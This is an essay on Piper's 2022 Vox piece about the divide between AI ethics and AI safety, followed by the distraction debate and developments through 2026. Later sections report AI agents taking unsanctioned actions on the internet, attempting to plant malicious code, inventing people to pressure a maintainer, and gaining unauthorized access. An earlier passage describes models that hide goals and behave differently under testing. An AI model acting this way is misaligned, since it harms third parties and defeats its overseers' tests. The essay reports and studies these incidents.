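# Kelsey Piper's 2022 Vox essay on the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

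## What the essay of August 2022 argued

Kelsey Piper's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* is a short essay about a quarrel among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. Vox, an American news site, published it on 10 August 2022 in Future Perfect, its section on important problems that get little coverage. Piper describes two groups of researchers. One works on harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, a field she calls AI ethics. The other works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, especially very capable future ones, to do what people want. She thinks the world needs both groups and that they have no good reason to dislike each other as much as they do.

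"Ethics camp" and "alignment camp" are convenient names for two tendencies. Plenty of researchers fit neither, and some fit both.

### Two fields and their grievances

AI ethics developed around evidence that automated systems treat some people worse than others. This is usually called algorithmic bias, which means that a system's outputs systematically disadvantage one group, often because the system learned from data that already contained the unfairness. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote one of the field's best-known studies, which found that facial recognition was less accurate on women and people of color, as Hao recalled in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

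Alignment came out of an internet subculture. In the 1990s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligent AI that would fix the world's problems, but at around 20 he concluded that such a machine would almost certainly go badly. His blog, LessWrong, drew together a community of self-described rationalists, and their worry grew into a research field, according to The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of a podcast series that Vox made. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes the field's problem as how to build AI systems that try to do what we want them to do. The label "AI safety" is somewhat ambiguous. It once covered practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, and some people now use it interchangeably with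 "alignment".

By mid-2022 both camps had grievances. In December 2020 Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. She said Google had fired her, but Google told staff she had resigned. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that more than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the episode "unprecedented research censorship". Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, connected it to older complaints about how Google handled internal critics.

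Four days before Piper's essay came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI, posted a long series of blunt opinions about AI policy on Twitter. Clark (2022) wrote that it was very hard to bring the AI world together because some people with long-term concerns "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms. He also wrote that raising alignment in public was like "signing up to be pelted with rotten vegetables, or called a bigot".

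### Where Piper stood

Piper already had ties to the AI safety side of this dispute. She discovered the rationalists at 15 through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote partly to draw readers to his blog. On The TED AI Show, she summarized his message as the claims that humans can probably build an AI smarter than themselves, perhaps within our lifetimes, and that getting it right is extraordinarily hard.

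At Stanford, Piper ran the student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She joined Vox's Future Perfect section in 2018. In an interview a few months later, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said she had taken the job "for EA reasons". The Rockefeller Foundation was funding the section with little editorial direction, and the section's founders wanted effective altruism to influence it heavily. Piper hoped that wider coverage would stop families and friends from thinking of "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing" when someone goes to work on AI risk.

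So Piper had a declared interest in making one camp's concern respectable. She presents each camp's complaint against the other, but she describes where AI is heading the way the alignment camp does.

### The argument, step by step

Piper starts by defining AI ethics as dealing with the moral concerns that AI systems raise, and she singles out data privacy and bias. Her example is a system that refuses women a credit limit it would grant men with identical qualifications. She defines AI alignment by the danger that our ways of training and overseeing AI systems will become less effective as the systems grow more powerful, and that we will eventually have handed humanity's future to systems whose goals we don't understand and can no longer influence.

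The essay's definition of AI ethics, "privacy and bias", is rather narrow. Clark estimated that about 95% of the immediate problems in AI policy came down to "who has power under capitalism", and much ethics research is about that question: which companies own the systems, who profits, and who has to live with the results. The definition leaves out most of this research, which matters later when Piper argues that the two camps are working on versions of one problem.

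Piper then argues that the two camps' daily work already overlaps, because both want to know what goes on inside AI models. A researcher who can see how a model arrives at an output can tell when it is discriminating or misleading, and the same knowledge is one route to alignment. This is the most concrete common ground in the essay. It also fits the history, since Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI whose every decision its builders could explain. Large language models, as Piper later said on the podcast, are the opposite.

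Piper writes that alignment is, in some ways, "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". In both cases, she argues, society is handing decisions to systems that it doesn't fully understand and can't always audit, and lawmakers know too little to regulate them well.

Piper wrote in Vox that the AI of 2022 was, in a sense, "stupid", with a narrow scope and limited computing power. It did harm mostly because it repeated the harms in its training data or because someone misused it on purpose. The danger was limited because the systems lacked a good model of the world and nobody had connected them to the levers of power. But some teams were training models to understand the world better, and others were working on AI-powered drones, bombs and factories. If both limits disappear while we still can't tell what goals the systems are pursuing, Piper expects disaster, possibly within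 a few decades.

The first future describes things that had already happened, and few in either camp would have disputed it. The second is an extrapolation that depends on a premise the passage mostly takes for granted, that a capable system would have goals of its own that conflict with ours and would act on them. A reader who doubts that premise could accept everything the passage says about drones and world models without expecting machines to end up in control, and might worry instead about the people who own the drones. Piper had made a longer case in an earlier Future Perfect article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, and the 2022 essay relies on similar arguments without repeating them.

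After arguing that the world needs both kinds of research, Piper turns to the hostility between the two camps. Ethics researchers complain that the alignment camp neglects real problems and obsesses over future ones that may never arrive. Piper cites Clark's post about people who ignore or minimize immediate harms. Clark was not in the ethics camp, so his remark is an admission from the other side and stronger evidence for the complaint.

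Alignment researchers complain, in turn, that much of the "ethics" work at big AI companies is public relations that lets a company say it cares and avoid embarrassment without changing the course of AI development. Clark's thread also supports this complaint. He called many corporate policy teams a second line of "brand defense", but he also gave a more sympathetic explanation, which is that these teams can't build anything themselves and have to bargain inside the company to get anything done. Piper reports similar complaints from ethics researchers, who say they would like to do more but their employers don't take them seriously. She cites a wry post by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who helped organize the 2018 staff walkouts, about the corporate approval such work requires.

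To support the public-relations charge, Piper adds that most AI ethics experts say in surveys that they don't expect top companies to start putting moral and social concerns first. She names no survey, but the most likely source is an online canvass that Pew Research Center and Elon University ran in the summer of 2020. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports the results. The canvass asked whether, by 2030, most AI systems in organizations of all sorts would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. Of about 600 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

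If that is the source, it only loosely supports the claim. The respondents were developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists, so ethicists were at most part of the group. The question was about organizations in general, not the top AI companies specifically. Pew also warned against projecting the results from its nonrandom sample onto a wider population. The canvass is decent evidence that the people Pew invited were pessimistic. It doesn't show that corporate ethics work is insincere, since a sincere ethics team can still fail to persuade its company.

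Piper then notes, as a partisan probably would not have, that many people in the alignment camp direct the same charge at their own colleagues. Plenty of work done in the name of alignment or safety also makes AI more powerful, and a pessimist could call nearly all of it AI development with better publicity. Some of the people Yudkowsky convinced that superintelligence was possible set out to build it, without fully taking in his warning about how badly it could go. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring the company, which Yudkowsky thinks is heading for catastrophe.

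Piper ends the essay by comparing AI with climate research. Climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't tend to condemn those who study its long-term effects, and people who model the worst cases don't tend to call work on this year's heat waves a waste of time. Piper thinks AI could be like that. She guesses that it isn't because the public understands little about AI, which makes attention and resources feel scarce, so a project that looks wrongheaded also looks like a threat to your own. The essay offers no measurements of this, and researchers only later tested whether attention to one kind of risk comes at the other's expense.

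### Is alignment the bias problem "writ large"?

If this phrase is right, the two camps are colleagues working on the same problem at different scales, and their quarrel is close to a misunderstanding.

A reader on the alignment side replied in 2022 that Piper had reached a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. The reader argued that bias is a bounded problem. A lender's biased model may wrong every woman who applies for credit, which is serious, but it only scores applications and can't end the human species. Alignment has to deal with systems that might take nearly any action. The reader also claimed that an advanced AI that merely reproduced the systemic racism of the United States would be in the top 0.01% of outcomes, which shows how far apart the camps can be. Someone who has spent ten years on racism in policing software probably wouldn't see the person making that claim as a colleague.

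Developers train a credit model on a bank's past decisions. If the bank gave women lower credit limits, the model learns to do the same, and the fault lies in the records. The economist Marcel Fafchamps, quoted by Rainie and colleagues, made this point about courts, where algorithms help to set bail and sentences. He said machine learning "would have worked fine" without the earlier discrimination. An auditor can look for the fault by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the limits that come back. This test works because the model handles a test application like any other.

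Alignment researchers worry about a fault that could persist even with clean records. Training rewards a system for behavior that looks right, so a system might behave well throughout training while pursuing some other goal that happened to earn the same rewards, then depart from what its designers intended once circumstances change. Specialists call this a failure of inner alignment. If the system can also tell a test from real use, the paired applications that exposed the credit problem would no longer show an auditor how it behaves in use. This makes the problem different from the credit problem in more than scale. Clark's thread describes a version of this fear, in which a future model "creatively lies/outsmarts us in a way we can't effectively measure".

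A complaint Dai makes in *The Artificiality of Alignment* also applies to Piper's phrase. Dai says that public debate confuses speculative future danger with present harm, and large general-purpose models with the statistical systems that make decisions about people. Piper's phrase invites both confusions, because her example of bias is a credit algorithm and she compares it with a system that nobody had built.

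Misaligned systems, rather than credit-scoring systems, link present AI to future AI. Dung argues that language models and game-playing programs are already misaligned in some cases, meaning that they pursue something other than what their designers wanted. He expects more capable systems to be harder to align and to do more damage when misaligned. His argument supports the continuity Piper wants between today's faults and tomorrow's, but it doesn't show that those faults are a form of discrimination.

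A "bounded" problem can still be hard. The 2022 reply itself cited a mathematical result showing that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals cannot both be achieved. Clark called bias "at least somewhat tractable" because people can measure and audit it, but elsewhere in the same thread he wrote that governments were drafting rules that presume an accurate way of measuring fairness, which did not exist. Piper's stated reason holds up well here, although the word "just" goes too far. Opaque models, weak audits and lawmakers who lack expertise are problems for both camps, and a better way of seeing inside a model would help both.

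### The climate comparison

Climate researchers can disagree about a great deal and still share a causal model. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, which causes this decade's heat waves, and further warming will cause the damage in 2100. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions reduces both, so researchers who work on present damage and those who work on the worst case want much the same policy.

Little of that carries over to AI. Fixing a bank's credit model, or going back to human loan officers, doesn't make a future superintelligence any safer, and a method for controlling a superintelligence might do nothing for a woman with an unfairly low credit limit. More important, the AI camps disagree about whether the catastrophe can happen at all. Clark wrote that many people in AI policy meetings assume that no system based on machine learning could ever be truly smart, and that they don't revise this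 assumption as the technology progresses. To someone who holds that view, alignment research looks like an expensive fantasy, and calling it work on "long-term effects" assumes the point in dispute. Many alignment researchers think disaster is likely unless somebody prevents it. The 2022 reply also contrasted this view with climate change, which it said threatens human survival only in its most extreme scenarios.

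The reply also argued that climate policy has known remedies, and cited the large American climate bill of that summer. Alignment had nothing comparable. The most robust-looking proposals Clark knew of called for full information sharing between the United States and China and constant monitoring of the software on every computer in the world. He called this "pretty hard to do".

The gap in remedies may exist because AI risk is a newer problem, though. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that scientists began to see warming as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, when few of today's solutions were in view. AI in 2022 may have resembled climate science at that earlier stage. Remedies can emerge over time. The two camps may also come to share a causal model, but only if evidence comes in that both accept.

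Piper's comparison with climate research still partly holds. For her argument to work, the two camps must accept that one group can study present harm while another studies a possible catastrophe, and that neither group's work is an insult to the other, but they don't have to agree on a forecast. Climate research shows that a field can work this way, but not that it will when half its members think the other half's subject is imaginary.

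Piper blames the hostility between the two camps on scarcity, but their factual dispute would produce much the same bitterness without it. If scarcity was the main cause, the quarrel should have cooled once the public began to pay attention to AI and money poured in, whereas a dispute over what is true would have continued in front of a bigger audience.

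## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms? The dispute of 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the dispute Piper had described was more heated and had a much bigger audience. Critics in the ethics camp now argued that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from the harms AI already does. This is called the crowding-out claim, or the distraction argument. Researchers can test it, unlike most of what the two camps allege about each other.

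### How the quarrel became public

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, among them Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on the dangers of large language models that was at the center of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google.

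Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter, which had cited their research. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed this themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after her time at Google, blames present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. So the two sides already wanted some of the same rules, and a good part of their dispute was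 about how to describe the risks.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence leaves out bias and every other present harm, although the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* mentioned "immediate AI risks" such as misinformation.

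The journal Nature answered in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves out other communities.

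Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note that the exchange over the pause letter made the tension between the camps widely known. People began to call it a schism. In July 2023 the linguist Bender objected that this word wrongly implies the two groups were once one. The history supports her, since the two fields have separate origins. Her objection also applies slightly to Piper's account in Vox, even though Piper wrote of "factions" rather than a schism, because factions usually belong to the same party.

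### Who wants whom to be quiet

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström concludes that calls for the other side to stop taking up public attention come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He had set out to describe a quarrel in which both sides make this complaint. The nearest equivalents he found on the safety side were an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons like one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who ranked machines that replace us as a more serious threat than discrimination but added that discrimination needs "to be confronted urgently".

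Häggström says his sympathies are with the safety side, and he signed the pause letter. He didn't count statements systematically, and part of his evidence is what safety researchers tell him in conversation. He also speculates about the psychology of ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future), as people tend to do with their opponents. Still, the public record of 2023 fits his finding. In August of that year, Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers worried about catastrophe, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people should talk about present harms too. It is hard to think of an equally prominent article from the ethics camp that defends talk about extinction.

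The asymmetry has a fairly innocent explanation. Safety researchers rarely doubt that biased systems exist, so they have no reason to want the subject dropped. Many ethics researchers think the extinction scenario is fiction, and if they are right, any time a minister spends on it is wasted. A camp that ministers already listen to also loses little by being gracious, or by ignoring the other side, which was Clark's complaint in 2022.

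Money was one reason the ethics camp felt outmatched. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the pause letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models.

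The dispute was also about access to governments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, recounts that by late 2023 the question of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and a speech in the European Parliament. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social consequences of AI, told Nature that the industry leaders' letters were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

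The dispute also drew on how companies had treated ethics researchers, especially Gebru. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Gebru and the writer Émile Torres also distrust the safety movement because it shares intellectual roots with people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Häggström rejects most of their case, but he concedes that the heads of the leading labs at least profess concern for safety and race ahead anyway.

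None of this shows that talk of extinction caused the neglect. A company can cut a trust-and-safety team simply to save money.

### The claim as a model

Häggström considers two neighboring fields within a larger one. Whether growth in one hurts the other depends on how the size of the larger field changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the public has 100 units of attention for the risks of AI, with 40 going to safety and 60 to ethics. If the total is fixed and attention to safety rises to 70, it crowds out attention to ethics, which has to fall to 30.

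Now suppose that alarming headlines bring in new people and the total grows to 200. If ethics gets 40% of the larger pool, it has 80 units, 20 more than before, even though its share has dropped from 60%. Ethics breaks even at a share of 30%, because 30% of 200 is the original 60. Below that, it has less than it started with. In general, the break-even share is ethics' original amount divided by the size of the new pool.

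Whether share or amount matters depends on the resource. A charity that needs to pay salaries cares about the amount of money it receives, while share matters at a summit with a fixed number of sessions, because a session given to one topic can't go to another.

In the second case, ChatGPT alone might have made the pool grow, and ethics might have reached 100 units if nobody had mentioned extinction. The rise from 60 to 80 would then hide a loss of 20. To test the claim, you need to know how much attention ethics would have received without talk of extinction, and you can't learn that from a chart of the attention it did receive.

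The people who make the distraction claim face the same difficulty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. In the paper's simpler explanation, ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which in turn made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did produce hype, someone would still have to show that the hype reduced work on present harms. The paper does grant that tech executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms.

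Even if crowding out is real, whether it is bad depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which even a perfect measurement of attention wouldn't settle. Meredith Whittaker called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and Häggström accepts that if this were true, there would be a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere. If it is false, some crowding out might be justified.

### What the tests found

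In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself nearer the safety camp, published one of the first attempts to examine the evidence. He compared several indicators from before and after the burst of extinction coverage that spring. Web searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and prominent critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of ethics groups, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year.

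Grunewald also used a statistical model of the search data to try to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general excitement about AI. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. The estimate for "AI ethics" was about −0.1.

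These results make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very implausible. They are much weaker evidence against a gradual loss of interest, or against the possibility that interest would otherwise have grown more. Grunewald admitted that his model surely missed some confounding factors and that foundations can take months to change course. Häggström, who wanted the claim to be false, sees the figures as clear evidence of a net gain for ethics in 2023 but draws no strong conclusion about the cause.

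An experiment can test cause more directly, because the researcher decides who sees what. Daniel Friedrich ran a small one in 2023 with 82 people, as a project for a course on AI safety. Some answered questions about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those who started with safety were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policies against it somewhat more (a standardized effect of 0.23). The reverse order had no significant effect. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. With so few participants, though, the modest effect on policy support could easily shrink or disappear in a repeat.

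The largest of these tests was *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). It reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short lead texts about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

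The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the crowding-out claim held for individual opinion, this concern should have fallen.

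One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (the adjusted P value was 0.051, and the threshold is 0.05). The third study was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category, and it found no such drop. But it included no British participants, so the effect could still be different among them. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

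People were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones on every measure except impact, whichever headlines they had seen. These results give little support to the view that talk of doom has captivated the public.

But reading five headlines in a survey isn't much like seeing front pages for a year. The ratings also let people mark everything as serious, because giving extinction a higher score doesn't leave fewer points for bias. The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one harm doesn't make people worry less about another, but they don't show what happens when someone has to choose, as a legislator with room for only one AI bill does.

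Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, responded publicly to the paper, saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, interprets the experiments more cautiously, as evidence against distraction in individuals that doesn't settle whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms.

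### Money, staff and law

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticized the pause letter on the grounds that it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. A survey of newspaper readers can't refute that, because it measures public concern, which doesn't fund anyone's work.

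The American record of 2023 doesn't support her view very well. President Biden's executive order on AI in October, the first big piece of American AI policy after the open letters, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that extinction talk diverts resources, called it "quite comprehensive". Narayanan thinks the two coalitions have helped each other in policy since then, though they have mostly been unwilling to work together.

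The critics have a stronger case in Britain. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people whom faulty systems had denied state benefits or asylum. The organizers answered that existing national and international processes could handle bias and misinformation better. That division of labor is reasonable if those processes actually address these problems.

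The government also set up an AI Safety Institute that year. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether any plan to address such harms remained.

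Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also retained one of the alignment camp's concerns, that risks might come "from the models themselves".

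Officials played down the change. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. When the government announced the change, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that the focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Either bias was dropped from the remit in 2025 or it had never been much more than a phrase in a speech, and ethics researchers could object to either.

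Talk of extinction probably didn't crowd out the subject the ethics camp cares about, even though one institution had covered both subjects and dropped that one. It also dropped the word "safety", and Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institution's focus shifted to national security and crime at a time when the government was keen to sound friendly to the industry. Knowing whether work on bias lost money would require the fairness schemes' budgets from before and after the change.

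### What is left of Piper's explanation

Piper's explanation for the hostility can hold even without crowding out, because it is about how scarce attention and resources *feel*. In the illustrative model, ethics gains 20 units, but its share falls from 60% to 40%. An ethics researcher who sees the other camp on front pages and at summits could easily experience that as a loss.

The asymmetry that Häggström found is harder for Piper to explain. If a sense of scarcity were the whole story, safety researchers would also ask ethics researchers to make room, at least in the years when they felt ignored, and mostly they don't. Disagreement about whether the catastrophe is real explains this better, though the feeling of scarcity may make that disagreement more bitter. The experiments don't show how much, because Friedrich, Hoes and Gilardi studied people's opinions about AI risks, and Piper's guess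 is about how researchers in the two camps see each other.

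## How the two expected futures compare with events up to December 2026

The quarrel over attention rests on a disagreement about what AI will do, and more than four years of events now bear on it. Piper's essay described AI that was narrow and, in a sense, "stupid" in 2022 but might bring disaster within a few decades. The ethics camp expected more of the harms it was already documenting.

### How far AI has outgrown "stupid"

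METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released five months before Piper's essay, had a horizon of about 36 seconds. By March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

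A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

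The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

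Models are also much better at work that a computer can check than at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "narrow" no longer describes AI, and "stupid" describes it only at some kinds of work. Piper had said that AI wouldn't stay stupid forever, and her prediction came true sooner than most readers in 2022 would have guessed.

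### Harm that nobody asked for

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

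The agent tried deception as one way to complete a difficult task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This differs from both sources of harm in Piper's essay, since the agent wasn't repeating an injustice in its training data and no bad actor was directing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online.

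In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), Gebru and Bender (2026) reject the idea that such incidents bring superintelligence closer. They attribute the incidents to poor security and argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame for the company's failures onto the product. AISI's account supports part of this argument. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

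Poor security explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it tried to deceive people, which it did even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A company can be careless and its model also misaligned, and the carelessness is a good reason to hold the company responsible.

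The incident supports only part of what the alignment camp expected. The agent pursued an assigned task by means its operators hadn't approved, which is roughly what alignment researchers had predicted capable systems would do. They worry more about a system that has a lasting goal of its own and hides it from its makers, and AISI's report doesn't show one. The sample is also tiny, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behavior is outside a test.

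### World models and levers of power

Piper didn't say what would count as "a good model of the world", so it is hard to judge whether AI now has one. An agent that researches a software project's maintainers and guesses what might persuade them has some model of how people behave. But Mythos 5 also often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues call its justifications for this invalid.

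These tests complicate Piper's argument that a poor world model limits the danger. The models were capable enough to act on the real world but failed to recognize it as real, or claimed to have failed, so a partial understanding may be riskier than a very poor or very good one.

The levers of power that Piper named are easier to check: drones, bombs, factories and precision manufacturing. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that letting Ukrainian drones navigate on their own during the last part of an attack had raised the share that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. People still chose the targets. Self-driving taxis now carry passengers in some cities and have a better safety record than human drivers, though Morris notes in *VET* (2026) that they have spread much more slowly than people first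 predicted.

Much of the connection has come through software, which isn't on Piper's list. Companies give AI agents internet access, accounts and permission to change code, and an agent with those permissions can do damage without a robot. Her claim that AI is cut off from the levers of power no longer holds, though no AI system commands an army or runs a government.

### Disaster "within decades"

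No catastrophe of the kind the alignment camp fears has happened. That is very weak evidence against a forecast that spans decades, and rising test scores don't prove the forecast right. The forecasters have, however, changed their estimates of how much time is left.

One reason is that AI now speeds up the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, treats the estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but he updates only moderately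 toward the further claim that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The supply of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Both claims concern how capable AI becomes, and even if they are true, a disaster would also require that people fail to control it.

### What became of the ethics camp's future

The harms that ethics researchers were documenting in 2022 persist. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent race and sex at random, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain a systematic gap in scores. The models scored Black men lower than comparable candidates and women higher. At a given cutoff, the gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly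 one to three percentage points.

The result for women is the opposite of Piper's credit-limit example. A model trained only to repeat an employer's old decisions would be unlikely to favor women where the employer hadn't. Developers adjust language models after initial training, and this may have shifted the scores in women's favor, although the experiment can't show that it did. "Copied bias" fairly described many older scoring systems, but it is too simple for these models.

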